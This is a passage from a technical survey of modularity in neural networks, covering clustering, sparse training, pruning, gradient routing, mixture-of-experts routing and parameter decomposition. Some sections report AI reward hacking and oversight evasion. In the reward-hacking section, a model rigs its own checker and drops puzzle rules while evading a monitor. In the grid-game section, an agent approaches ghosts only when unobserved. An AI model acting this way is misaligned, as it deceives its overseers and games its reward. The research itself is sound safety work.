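The largest model in the study was GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The researchers made its MLP weights as clustered as they could without hurting performance, then ran the model with only one of its four clusters switched on at a time. Of the predictions the intact model got right, about 30% needed more than one cluster when the model was fine-tuned without the penalty, compared with about 1% when it was fine-tuned with it.

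Golechha and colleagues present this as evidence of specialisation, but results in their appendix suggest otherwise. For many of the clustered model's predictions, three of the four clusters were each sufficient alone. If the clusters were specialised, usually only one would have been sufficient. Either the clusters duplicate one another, or most of these predictions hardly depend on the clustered neurons. In the language model, then, the penalty improved the score without clear evidence that the clusters specialised.

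### A charge for distance

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, adapted the idea of a wiring cost from biology to gradient descent. Brains pay more for longer connections, but an ordinary network pays the same for a connection between any two neurons in adjacent layers. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position on a plane and charges each connection

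(*A* × sideways distance + *y*) × |weight|

where *y* is the distance between layers and *A* sets the price of sideways distance. If *A* is zero, this is ordinary L1 regularisation. With an *A* of 2 and a *y* of 0.1, a connection between neurons half a unit apart costs eleven times as much as an equally strong connection between neurons directly opposite each other.

Gradient descent can weaken a heavily penalised connection but can't move the neurons it joins closer together. Every few hundred steps, the method therefore swaps the positions of the most strongly connected neurons in each layer with those of others in the same layer whenever this lowers the total penalty. Each neuron keeps its connections when it moves, so the network's output doesn't change.

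The results were easy to see in a drawing of the network. In one test, a network had to calculate two formulas that shared no inputs, *x*₂² + sin(π*x*₄) and (*x*₁ + *x*₃)³. It split into two parts with no visible connections between them, one for each formula. So few weights remained that Liu and colleagues could read off how the network squared a number:

*x*² ≈ −1.33*x* + 1.84σ(1.53*x*)

where σ is the network's activation function. For inputs of 1 and −1, this gives 0.98 and 0.83 instead of 1. An explanation this exact goes well beyond a better score, because a reader can predict the errors as well as the right answers.

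Visible modules could not always be separated. A network trained on addition modulo 59 developed three parallel modules, and removing one cut the network's accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on which was removed. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but each module probably supplies something the others lack, because if each could find the answer alone, the remaining two would still agree on it. An analyst would therefore have to understand all three modules and how the network combines them.

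The arrangement of modules was also sensitive to the starting weights. Random changes to these weights with a standard deviation of one millionth led to a noticeably different network, although the general tree-like pattern remained. Knowing how the modules are arranged in one trained network may therefore be of limited use for understanding another.

The effect on performance varied by task. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and networks trained on modular addition stayed at 100%. On two of the three sets of formulas, the error rose roughly eightfold and elevenfold but stayed small. The experiments ran on a laptop processor in at most two hours. The largest networks were a digit classifier and a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work on larger problems.

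### Deleting nearly every weight

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI went further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by limiting how many connections a model can have. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero in the sparsest models.

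This method aims to make the circuit for each task small enough for people to understand, and doesn't divide the model into clusters. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units that could perform it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

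The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

A circuit for nested lists provides better evidence of understanding because it led to a prediction. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete sparse model failed in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability, which had not been trained to be readable.

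Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and explaining each by hand took a researcher about a day. Even these circuits were not fully isolated. The units in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and those in the nested-list circuit have 283, not counting some components that the researchers left out of their description. The nested-list circuit would probably be difficult to trace without already knowing its task.

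Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Much of the inefficiency arises because computer chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but handle scattered ones badly. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. In a forum comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the inefficiency a "terrible cost" and describes having to train new models as a drawback accepted to get clean circuits.

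Model size is the other limit. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved its ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes this as a challenge. By comparison, the language models in which Han and colleagues found specialised neurons have 24 to 123 billion parameters.

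### Whether the small circuits are real

A search for the smallest circuit that performs a task might find one that the model doesn't use. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with three tasks in ordinary English. Sparse models clearly had smaller circuits on two of the tasks. On the third, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

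Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when", in places where English calls for "he" or "she". The search found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed only about ten units, so the method favours real behaviour to some extent. But finding a small, accurate circuit is weak evidence that the model uses that circuit to perform the task.

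Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that named one man and one woman. A circuit could then succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender, and the full model got 81% of those sentences right. The search often returned a circuit that got nearly all of them wrong, so its rule couldn't explain the model's behaviour.

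One cause may be that transformers rescale their activations at each layer. Switching off most units shrinks the total signal, so the rescaling magnifies what remains, and a few units can appear to do the work of many. Drori also set unused units to zero. Gao and colleagues instead froze them at their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The nested-list result is less open to this objection because Gao and colleagues confirmed their prediction on the complete model.

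Examining individual weights without searching for a circuit also avoids the problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. But the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so explaining individual weights doesn't yet explain the model's behaviour.

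The timing of pruning also matters. Zhang trained a transformer to classify images, pruned it, then trained it further to recover its accuracy. Zhang measured modularity by how far the n-cut of each MLP fell below that of shuffled copies. This gap grew from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed, and to 1.03 with 90% removed. Accuracy fell by a few points at 70% and about 20 points at 90%.

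The model's decisions became no simpler. Zhang looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units, that could reproduce the model's decisions about one class, and limited the rescaling that can make circuits look too small. These circuits contained 15.0% of all units on average in the original model, and were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger in the pruned models. They contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. A model can therefore have a low n-cut and circuits with few connections without being any easier to understand. Gao and colleagues' main measure also counts connections, though Drori counted units and still found smaller circuits on two tasks.

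Since sparse training is too expensive for the most capable models, Gao and colleagues tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model along with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models in both directions at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar edit for a second task had a weaker effect.

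They suggest building a sparse model of this kind for a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or the pursuit of goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's forum post about the work, asked how the method would scale to the circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons and one attention head.

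## Removing, steering or redirecting one part of a network

Developers may be able to use a module without understanding how it works. If one part of a network holds a dangerous skill, they could delete that part before release. If different parts produce different behaviours, they could strengthen or weaken one, and if one part holds the network's goal, they could try to change that goal. Most experiments so far have tested deletion.

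### What removal requires

Deleting part of a network removes a capability and leaves others intact only if that part contains the whole capability and little else depends on the part. The second condition is easier to test. Researchers can delete the part and measure performance on other tasks, much as Han and colleagues did across domains. The most important tests are on closely related subjects, where damage is most likely.

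A network that performs poorly after a deletion may still hold most of the knowledge behind the deleted capability and lack only one step needed to express it. To test whether the capability is really gone, researchers fine-tune the network on a few examples of it and see how fast it returns. The best comparison is with a network that never had the capability, which they can produce by data filtering, or removing the relevant texts before training.

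Suppose a network answers 80% of virology questions correctly, but only 30% after part of it is deleted. If fine-tuning on 100 examples brings it back to 75%, while a network trained on data without virology reaches only 40% after the same fine-tuning, then the deletion left most of the capability in the network.

### Pruning neurons after training

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove skills from language models that other people had trained in the ordinary way. They gave each neuron the score

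score = average activity on text to forget / (average activity on text to keep + ε)

where activity is the absolute value of the activation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activity of 0.6 on computer code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6. A neuron with 2.0 on code and 1.0 on general text scores only about 2, so it survives longer although it is more active on code. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the highest-scoring 2% of neurons, recalculated the scores and repeated. They recalculated because other neurons can take over a job once the usual ones are gone.

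In OPT-6.7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy at predicting code by about 35% and accuracy on general text by 5%. When code accuracy was reduced by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

Toxic language was easier to remove. Pruning 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large cut the share of toxic comments it generated from 3.5% to 0.3% and raised its perplexity on ordinary text only from 18.0 to 18.5.

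So the second condition holds fairly well for toxicity but only partly for code. Pochinkov and Schoots didn't test the first condition, because retraining large models is expensive. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites other research in which pruned models very quickly relearned a deleted concept, and suggests that the exact part responsible for a task may be very hard to find after training. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that deleting particular attention heads can remove specific capabilities, but also cites evidence that editing the weights where something is stored is not always the best way to change behaviour.

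Pochinkov and Schoots expected dropout to make skills harder to separate by creating redundancy, but skills were easier to separate in the model trained with dropout. Pruning MLP neurons in that model, OPT-1.3B, lowered accuracy on code by up to 59.6 points more than accuracy on general text. In Pythia-1.4B, trained without dropout, the largest gap was 46.2 points. If dropout produces near-copies, as Lange and colleagues found, the copies would respond to the same text and get similar scores, so pruning might remove them all. The two models also differ in other ways, including their activation functions, so dropout may not be the cause.

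### Choosing where a skill is stored

Gradient routing avoids the search for the right neurons, because developers decide before training where the network will store a skill. In its simplest version, the network processes every example as usual, but each weight changes by

new weight = old weight − λ × *m* × gradient

where *m* is 1 if that example is allowed to change that weight and 0 if it isn't. For a text about virology, *m* could be 1 in a small reserved group of neurons and 0 everywhere else. After training, developers delete the reserved group.

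Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing has an advantage over leaving the labelled virology texts out of training, because labels are never complete and gradient routing can also capture much of what the network learns from unlabelled texts. They call this absorption. Once the reserved neurons have learned something about viruses, they become active on unlabelled virology texts too and help to predict them. That leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so it learns less about viruses.

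One test of gradient routing used a small model trained on children's stories and treated stories about trees and forests as the material to forget. When only some of those stories had labels, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict them than filtering the labeled stories out of the training data did. It also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

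A larger experiment had the same problem. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts relevant to bioweapons, but by 1.94 on general web text, so the rest of the model evidently depended on them. Briefly fine-tuning the model on general text repaired most of the damage. After the researchers then retrained it on two of the biology texts, its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on general text. This suggests that some knowledge was gone, although retraining on two texts is a very weak attempt to recover it.

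In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced the side effects by switching off the reserved part during some of the training, so that the network learned to work without it. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. The model needed about 5% to 6% more computation than an ordinary one to reach the same performance on general subjects.

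They then fine-tuned the model on biology until it was as good at predicting biology articles as a model trained on all of Wikipedia. The table compares it with two filtered models and with a standard unlearning method, RMU, which corrupts a trained model's internal representations of a subject.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
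| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 350 | 92 million |

By this test, the reserved part held nearly everything filtering would have kept out. The model was slightly worse than the filtered ones on other subjects, which may explain some of the result. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with a filtered model that they had stopped training early to match its general performance. The two relearned biology similarly in the later stages.

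They also measured how much knowledge ended up in the rest of the network. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

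### One model with several removable skills

A developer might want to give virologists a model that knows virology and give everyone else one that doesn't. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each version. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead added four small modules to a model with 800 million parameters, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching each module on or off gives 2⁴ = 16 versions from one training run.

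Texts on a module's subject always update that module, and half the time they also update the shared weights. The shared weights therefore learn some of each subject, which helps performance but makes removal less complete. During a fifth of the training on general text, a randomly chosen module is switched on, so the shared weights learn to work with or without the modules.

Roland and colleagues express performance as a compute ratio:

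(training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss) / (the ordinary model's full training)

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as an ordinary one. Removal should lower the ratio, but rarely to 0, because general knowledge of English and science helps to predict a virology paper. In a test on children's stories, a filtered model that had never seen stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them. The modular model scored 0.61 with its module for those stories turned off.

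When only half of the training data had labels, the removed subjects averaged 0.60 in the modular model and 0.85 after filtering. When all the data had labels, the two methods performed about equally, as did a simpler alternative that trains a model on filtered data and then adds a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) for each subject. Unlike the modules, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once.

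Removal and filtering both became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and their test of relearning used only about half a million tokens per subject. They also didn't test the effect of later training the models to follow instructions.

Better routing won't help if a dangerous skill and a useful one depend on the same knowledge. For example, general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon, but deleting all of it would make the model useless to biologists. Users can also supply the missing information in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

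### Confining a habit of cheating

All these experiments removed knowledge, which developers can identify by the subject of a text. A tendency such as deception is harder to label. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training by exploiting a flaw in the task.

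The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on a puzzle that asks the player to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model wrote both a solution and a program to check it, and earned the reward if the solution passed that check. It could cheat by writing a check that always passes, by removing the rule about using each number once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The researchers' monitor could detect only the first kind of cheating.

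Penalising detected cheating stopped the first kind, but the model then removed the rule in about 26% of its attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest.

Ward and colleagues instead kept the reward unchanged and used the monitor to decide which weights to update. They added two sets of neurons to the model, one of which they planned to delete. When the monitor flagged an attempt, they updated only the set to be deleted. Otherwise, they updated both sets. They also trained the model on separate programming problems with the set to be deleted switched off, so that the model would work without it.

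Before deletion, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated, and on a version of the puzzle that made cheating impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. A model with both sets of neurons but no routing still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the same deletion, so the lower cheating rate was due to the routing.

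The other kinds of cheating didn't emerge during training, probably because the model already earned its reward with the first kind and had little to gain from finding another. Absorption may also contribute in other settings, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for it weak.

They also fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on records of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. When they then told the model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest records cheated on about 30%. These figures come from one training run per method. Without the instruction, models trained with nearly all the methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the experiment is less informative about normal use.

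The method can fail if useful skills end up in the neurons that developers delete, or if a model cheats on every attempt and so has no honest attempts to learn from. If the reserved neurons learn only the detectable form of cheating, other forms may remain after deletion. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules, and the researchers had designed their blind spots. Even so, the method is more relevant to alignment than removing knowledge of biology, because it changes what a model tends to do and not only what it knows.

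### Running a model on a few of its experts

Gradient routing requires someone to name the modules in advance. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model that learns to group its experts using only the boundaries between documents. The model has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. Each token uses eight experts per layer. One is always active, and the router chooses the others.

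Instead of choosing experts separately for each token, EMO's router first averages its preferences over a whole document and selects the most preferred experts as a pool. Every token must then use experts from that pool. Suppose a document has two tokens, each token uses one expert, and the pool holds two:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference of first token | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
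| Preference of second token | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.10 | 0.275 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2, so the second token, which would have used expert 4, has to use expert 2 instead. Because the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject, restricting them to a shared pool encourages groups of experts to specialise by subject. The size of the pool varies randomly during training so that the model can later run with different numbers of experts.

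Wang and colleagues then kept only the experts that the router favoured for a given subject and tested the model on exam questions in that subject. They did the same with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

| Experts kept | Points lost by EMO | Points lost by ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 | about 10 |
| 12.5% | about 3 | about 15 |

With all its experts available, EMO performed about as well as the ordinary model on most tests, but it scored 12.0% on a set of mathematics word problems, compared with the ordinary model's 13.9%. When the researchers clustered tokens by which experts processed them, EMO's clusters corresponded to subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics, while the ordinary model's corresponded to types of word, such as prepositions and proper names.

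These results show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but not that the other experts lack it, which removal requires. To test that, researchers would have to delete the mathematics experts and check whether the rest of the model fails at mathematics. Salomone and colleagues ran this kind of test on an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, and only its Arabic experts clearly passed. Wang and colleagues propose switching off EMO's experts on adult content in products for children, or restricting access to its biomedical experts. The attention layers and the always-active expert would stay in place and could retain some of the knowledge.

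In a first attempt at updating one part of the model separately, they fine-tuned a group of 32 experts by itself and put it back. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the fine-tuned group alone.

### Steering

Steering changes how much a part contributes while the network runs, and it doesn't require that part to hold a whole capability. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the token "California" to a single number in the residual stream. That number also came to represent related words that they had not routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento". Adding a constant to the number made the model write about California.

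Developers can also build experts for different kinds of thinking, as AlKhamissi and colleagues do in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026). These are the brain-like experts that Han and colleagues mention.

Cloud and colleagues steered an agent's behaviour in a very simple game. The agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, with a diamond in one and a ghost in another. The researchers wanted it to go to the diamond, but in most training games they couldn't see which of the two it had reached. The agent could tell which squares they could see. With ordinary rewards and penalties, it learned to avoid ghosts when the researchers could see them and to approach nearby ghosts when they couldn't.

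The researchers then gave the agent two experts. They used the games they could see to route what the agent learned about diamonds to one expert and what it learned about ghosts to the other. Running only the diamond expert made the agent seek diamonds even when nobody could check. With 5% of squares visible, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much visibility. But the method works only if the remaining expert can act sensibly alone, which Cloud and colleagues say is not true in general.

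### Retargeting the search

A system that pursues goals may contain a search process, which considers possible plans and selects those that best achieve a target. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes that developers find this process, find the system's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, and make that concept the target. Wentworth suggests that "what the user intends" might be an easier target to express than "human values".

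The proposal assumes that the system has a usable concept of the chosen target. It also assumes that the system has a general-purpose search process that is separate enough from its current target for developers to substitute another. If both assumptions hold, developers no longer have to worry that training has given the system the wrong goal. They still have to choose the right one, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

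Shah doubted that advanced systems would work this way. Searching through every possible plan takes far too much computation, so a system might consider only ten and choose the best. Most of its behaviour would then depend on how it came up with those ten, which changing the target might not affect. He also noted that the proposal needs very good interpretability tools, while some other alignment methods can benefit from weak ones.

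Wentworth replied that a search process can generate its own shortcuts for new targets. For example, to find a route through a maze, it can first ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide, which works for any destination. Shah accepted that a system could be built this way, but still expected real ones to rely more on shortcuts specific to their training.

Another commenter replying to Wentworth gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised methods for judging who is likely to win. If someone changed its target to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the specialised methods would no longer help. A retargeted AI system might therefore be much less capable than unmodified competitors. Someone else answered that an inefficient system could still be good enough if developers retargeted all the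 relevant systems.

The target concept may also cause trouble. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that a system could have concepts corresponding to what people care about, but that these might be very fuzzy. A search process that pursued a fuzzy concept could favour plans that fit it only loosely.

The agent in the grid game offers limited support for retargeting. Its designers changed its destination by choosing one of its two internal parts, and the change held in situations they couldn't supervise. But they had created both parts for that purpose, and each had already learned to reach its own destination. Wentworth's proposal needs a search process that nobody designed and that can pursue a target it wasn't trained on.

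## When neurons and weights are the wrong units

Deleting or redirecting part of a network works only if researchers have identified that part's boundaries correctly. Most clustering methods group neurons, and many rely on weight sizes. Both choices can mislead researchers even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

### One function, many graphs

The ReLU activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose a hidden ReLU neuron has one incoming and one outgoing connection, both with a weight of 1. An input of 3 then produces an output of 3. If the incoming weight becomes 10 and the outgoing weight 0.1, the neuron's activation rises to 30, but the output is still 3. The output stays the same for every other input too. But in a graph that uses the weights as connection strengths, the neuron is now tied 100 times more strongly to its input than to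 its output.

Rescaling can create clusters from nothing. In a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, let all eight weights be 1. The best division into two groups has an n-cut of 1, the score of a network with no structure. Now multiply the first hidden neuron's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, and do the reverse for the second. The first neuron now groups with the inputs and the second with the outputs. Only four connections cross between the groups, each with a weight of 0.1:

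n-cut = 0.4/40.4 + 0.4/40.4 ≈ 0.02

Rescaling can make a network look almost perfectly modular without changing any of its outputs. Comparing the network with shuffled copies may not reveal this, because shuffling can scatter the large weights that rescaling concentrated on one neuron.

When Filan and colleagues used their regulariser, they blocked this rescaling by resetting the scale of each hidden neuron's weights after every training step. With no bias, both versions of the single neuron end up with an incoming weight of about 1.41 and an outgoing weight of about 0.71, so they get the same score. They chose a scale that preserves the benefits of a standard method for setting starting weights, but a different scale would give different scores.

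Their measurements of ordinary perceptrons had no such correction, so they depend partly on the scale the weights happened to have after training. Attention layers can be rescaled in a similar way. A head compares tokens by multiplying a "query" from one by a "key" from another, so multiplying its query weights by ten and dividing its key weights by ten doesn't change the result.

### More features than neurons

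A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, have to record which of three features is present. The network can give each feature its own pair of activations, with the three pairs pointing in evenly spaced directions. To score a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's current activation by the corresponding value in that feature's pair, adds the two products, and sets the score to zero if it is negative.

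| Feature present | N1 | N2 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

This works perfectly for one feature at a time. If two features are present, their activations add and both scores fall to 0.5. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and every score is zero. Superposition is therefore most useful for features that rarely occur together.

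Two neurons can form at most two groups, so no division of them can separate three features. Ablation can also mislead. Switching off N1 erases feature 1 and lowers the scores for features 2 and 3 to 0.75. Switching off N2 leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 impossible to tell apart. An experimenter who tested only feature 1 might conclude that N1 was feature 1's module, although N1 also carries part of the information about the other two.

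Computations can share neurons in a similar way. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, each of a different input. Giving each function its own neuron would have covered only half the functions. The network did better by using several neurons for each function and reusing neurons across functions. Any division of these neurons into groups would probably split many of the functions between groups.

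### The residual stream

In a multilayer perceptron, each layer passes its output only to the next, but a transformer's residual stream lets a neuron in the first layer directly affect every later layer. In a four-layer transformer with 3,072 MLP neurons per layer, about 57 million pairs of neurons could interact this way.

Researchers could make each number in the stream a node in the graph and connect it to everything that reads or writes it. But the numbers need not mean anything by themselves. A stream of two numbers might carry one message from component A to A′ and another from B to B′. If A and A′ use only the first number, and B and B′ only the second, the graph splits into two groups with an n-cut of 0.

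In many transformers, one can rotate the stream's directions and adjust the weights that write to it and read from it, without changing the model's output. After a 45-degree rotation, A and A′ use the two numbers with weights of 0.71 and 0.71, while B and B′ use −0.71 and 0.71. A's message still doesn't reach B′, because its two parts cancel:

0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0

But the graph contains only the weights' absolute values, which are now all equal, so its lowest n-cut is 1. The rotation has hidden the network's two real modules, which is the opposite error to the false modules that rescaling created.

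Wang's map of GPT-2 avoids this problem because rotating the residual stream doesn't change the overlap between the directions in which heads write and read. But the map assigns each head to a single community, which is a mistake if a head takes part in several computations.

### Many explanations of one network

Researchers also have to choose the number of groups. Filan and colleagues found significant clusterability with four or more groups but not with two, and Yu and colleagues' writing module split into three when they asked for more modules. These results might reflect a hierarchy, in which large modules contain smaller ones, or they might mean that the network has no single correct division.

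Comparing neurons two at a time can also miss a group entirely, as Lange and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose neurons A and B are each independently active half the time, and C is active when exactly one of them is. Any two of the neurons then determine the third, but every pair looks unrelated because knowing whether one neuron is active doesn't help predict whether another is.

C computes the XOR function. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used XOR to test whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tried every possible circuit within it. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own.

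They looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. The choice of interpretation matters because XOR can be written as several formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in reverse, starting with two candidate formulas and looking for places where the network might implement them. Both formulas fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

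No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the problem grew with network size. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, even though the researchers skipped the largest circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because a circuit with one harmless connection added counts as a new circuit. XOR is also an unusually small task. In networks trained to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell until there were about four gates, then stopped falling significantly. Language models learn far more tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations. But size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

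Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. That may be enough for many engineering purposes, but it is less reassuring for Filan's plan, which relies on inspection to predict behaviour that tests can't reveal. Two circuits that agree on every tested input can disagree on a new one. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this problem, because simplicity didn't identify a single explanation in these experiments, and a circuit with one extra neuron may still be the right one.

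### Grouping features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary can contain more directions than the layer has neurons, so it could hold all three features from the two-neuron example.

Researchers can then group these features instead of neurons. Yuxiao Li, Max Tegmark and others grouped features in Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google, based on which ones were active on the same text. Features for mathematics and code formed a distinct group. Features in the same broad group also tended to point in similar directions, far more than by chance.

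Dictionary learning deals with superposition but introduces another arbitrary choice, the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, a general feature often splits into several narrow ones. The features describe what a network represents, but don't directly show which weights produce or use those representations.

In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq of the AI Safety Camp team and others proposed the local interaction basis, which aims to make the connections between features sparse. The method discards directions in a layer's activations that have no effect on later layers, then aligns the rest with the directions through which one layer influences the next. The result is a graph of features and their interactions.

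On networks trained for modular addition and CIFAR-10, the method found features that interacted more sparsely than those from principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which activations vary most. It brought no substantial improvement on language models. Superposition may be one reason, because a basis can't contain more directions than the layer has neurons and so can't separate three features stored in two neurons.

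### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights instead of its activations. Each component has a value for every weight in the network, though in simple cases most of these values are zero, and the components add up to the original weights. A weight of 3 could be the sum of 2 from one component and 1 from another.

Suppose each feature in the two-neuron network has its own input. The second input has a weight of −0.5 to N1 and 0.87 to N2. Those two weights, with zeros everywhere else, form one component, and the weights from the other two inputs form two more. When only feature 2 is present, the network needs only feature 2's component. The components separate the three features even though the features share both neurons.

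Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. They train the components to satisfy three conditions:

- The components must add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- Each component should be simple, involving few layers and few directions within each layer.

At each training step, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for the current inputs. It then runs the network with only the most important components and adjusts them to match the original output.

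The researchers tested the method on toy networks whose correct components they thought they knew. In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the method found a component for each function. It also worked when the 50 neurons were split between two layers, although more of the components then mixed two functions. But each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the user has to guess in advance how many components are active at once.

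*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation needed by splitting each weight matrix into small pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in a layer's input and contributes to one direction in its output. For every input, the method predicts an importance score, *g*, between 0 and 1 for each piece, then multiplies the piece by a random number between *g* and 1. A piece with a score of 0.2 can shrink to as little as a fifth of its size, while a piece with a score of 1 is unchanged. Training pushes the scores down, so a piece should keep a high score only if the network's output would be worse without it.

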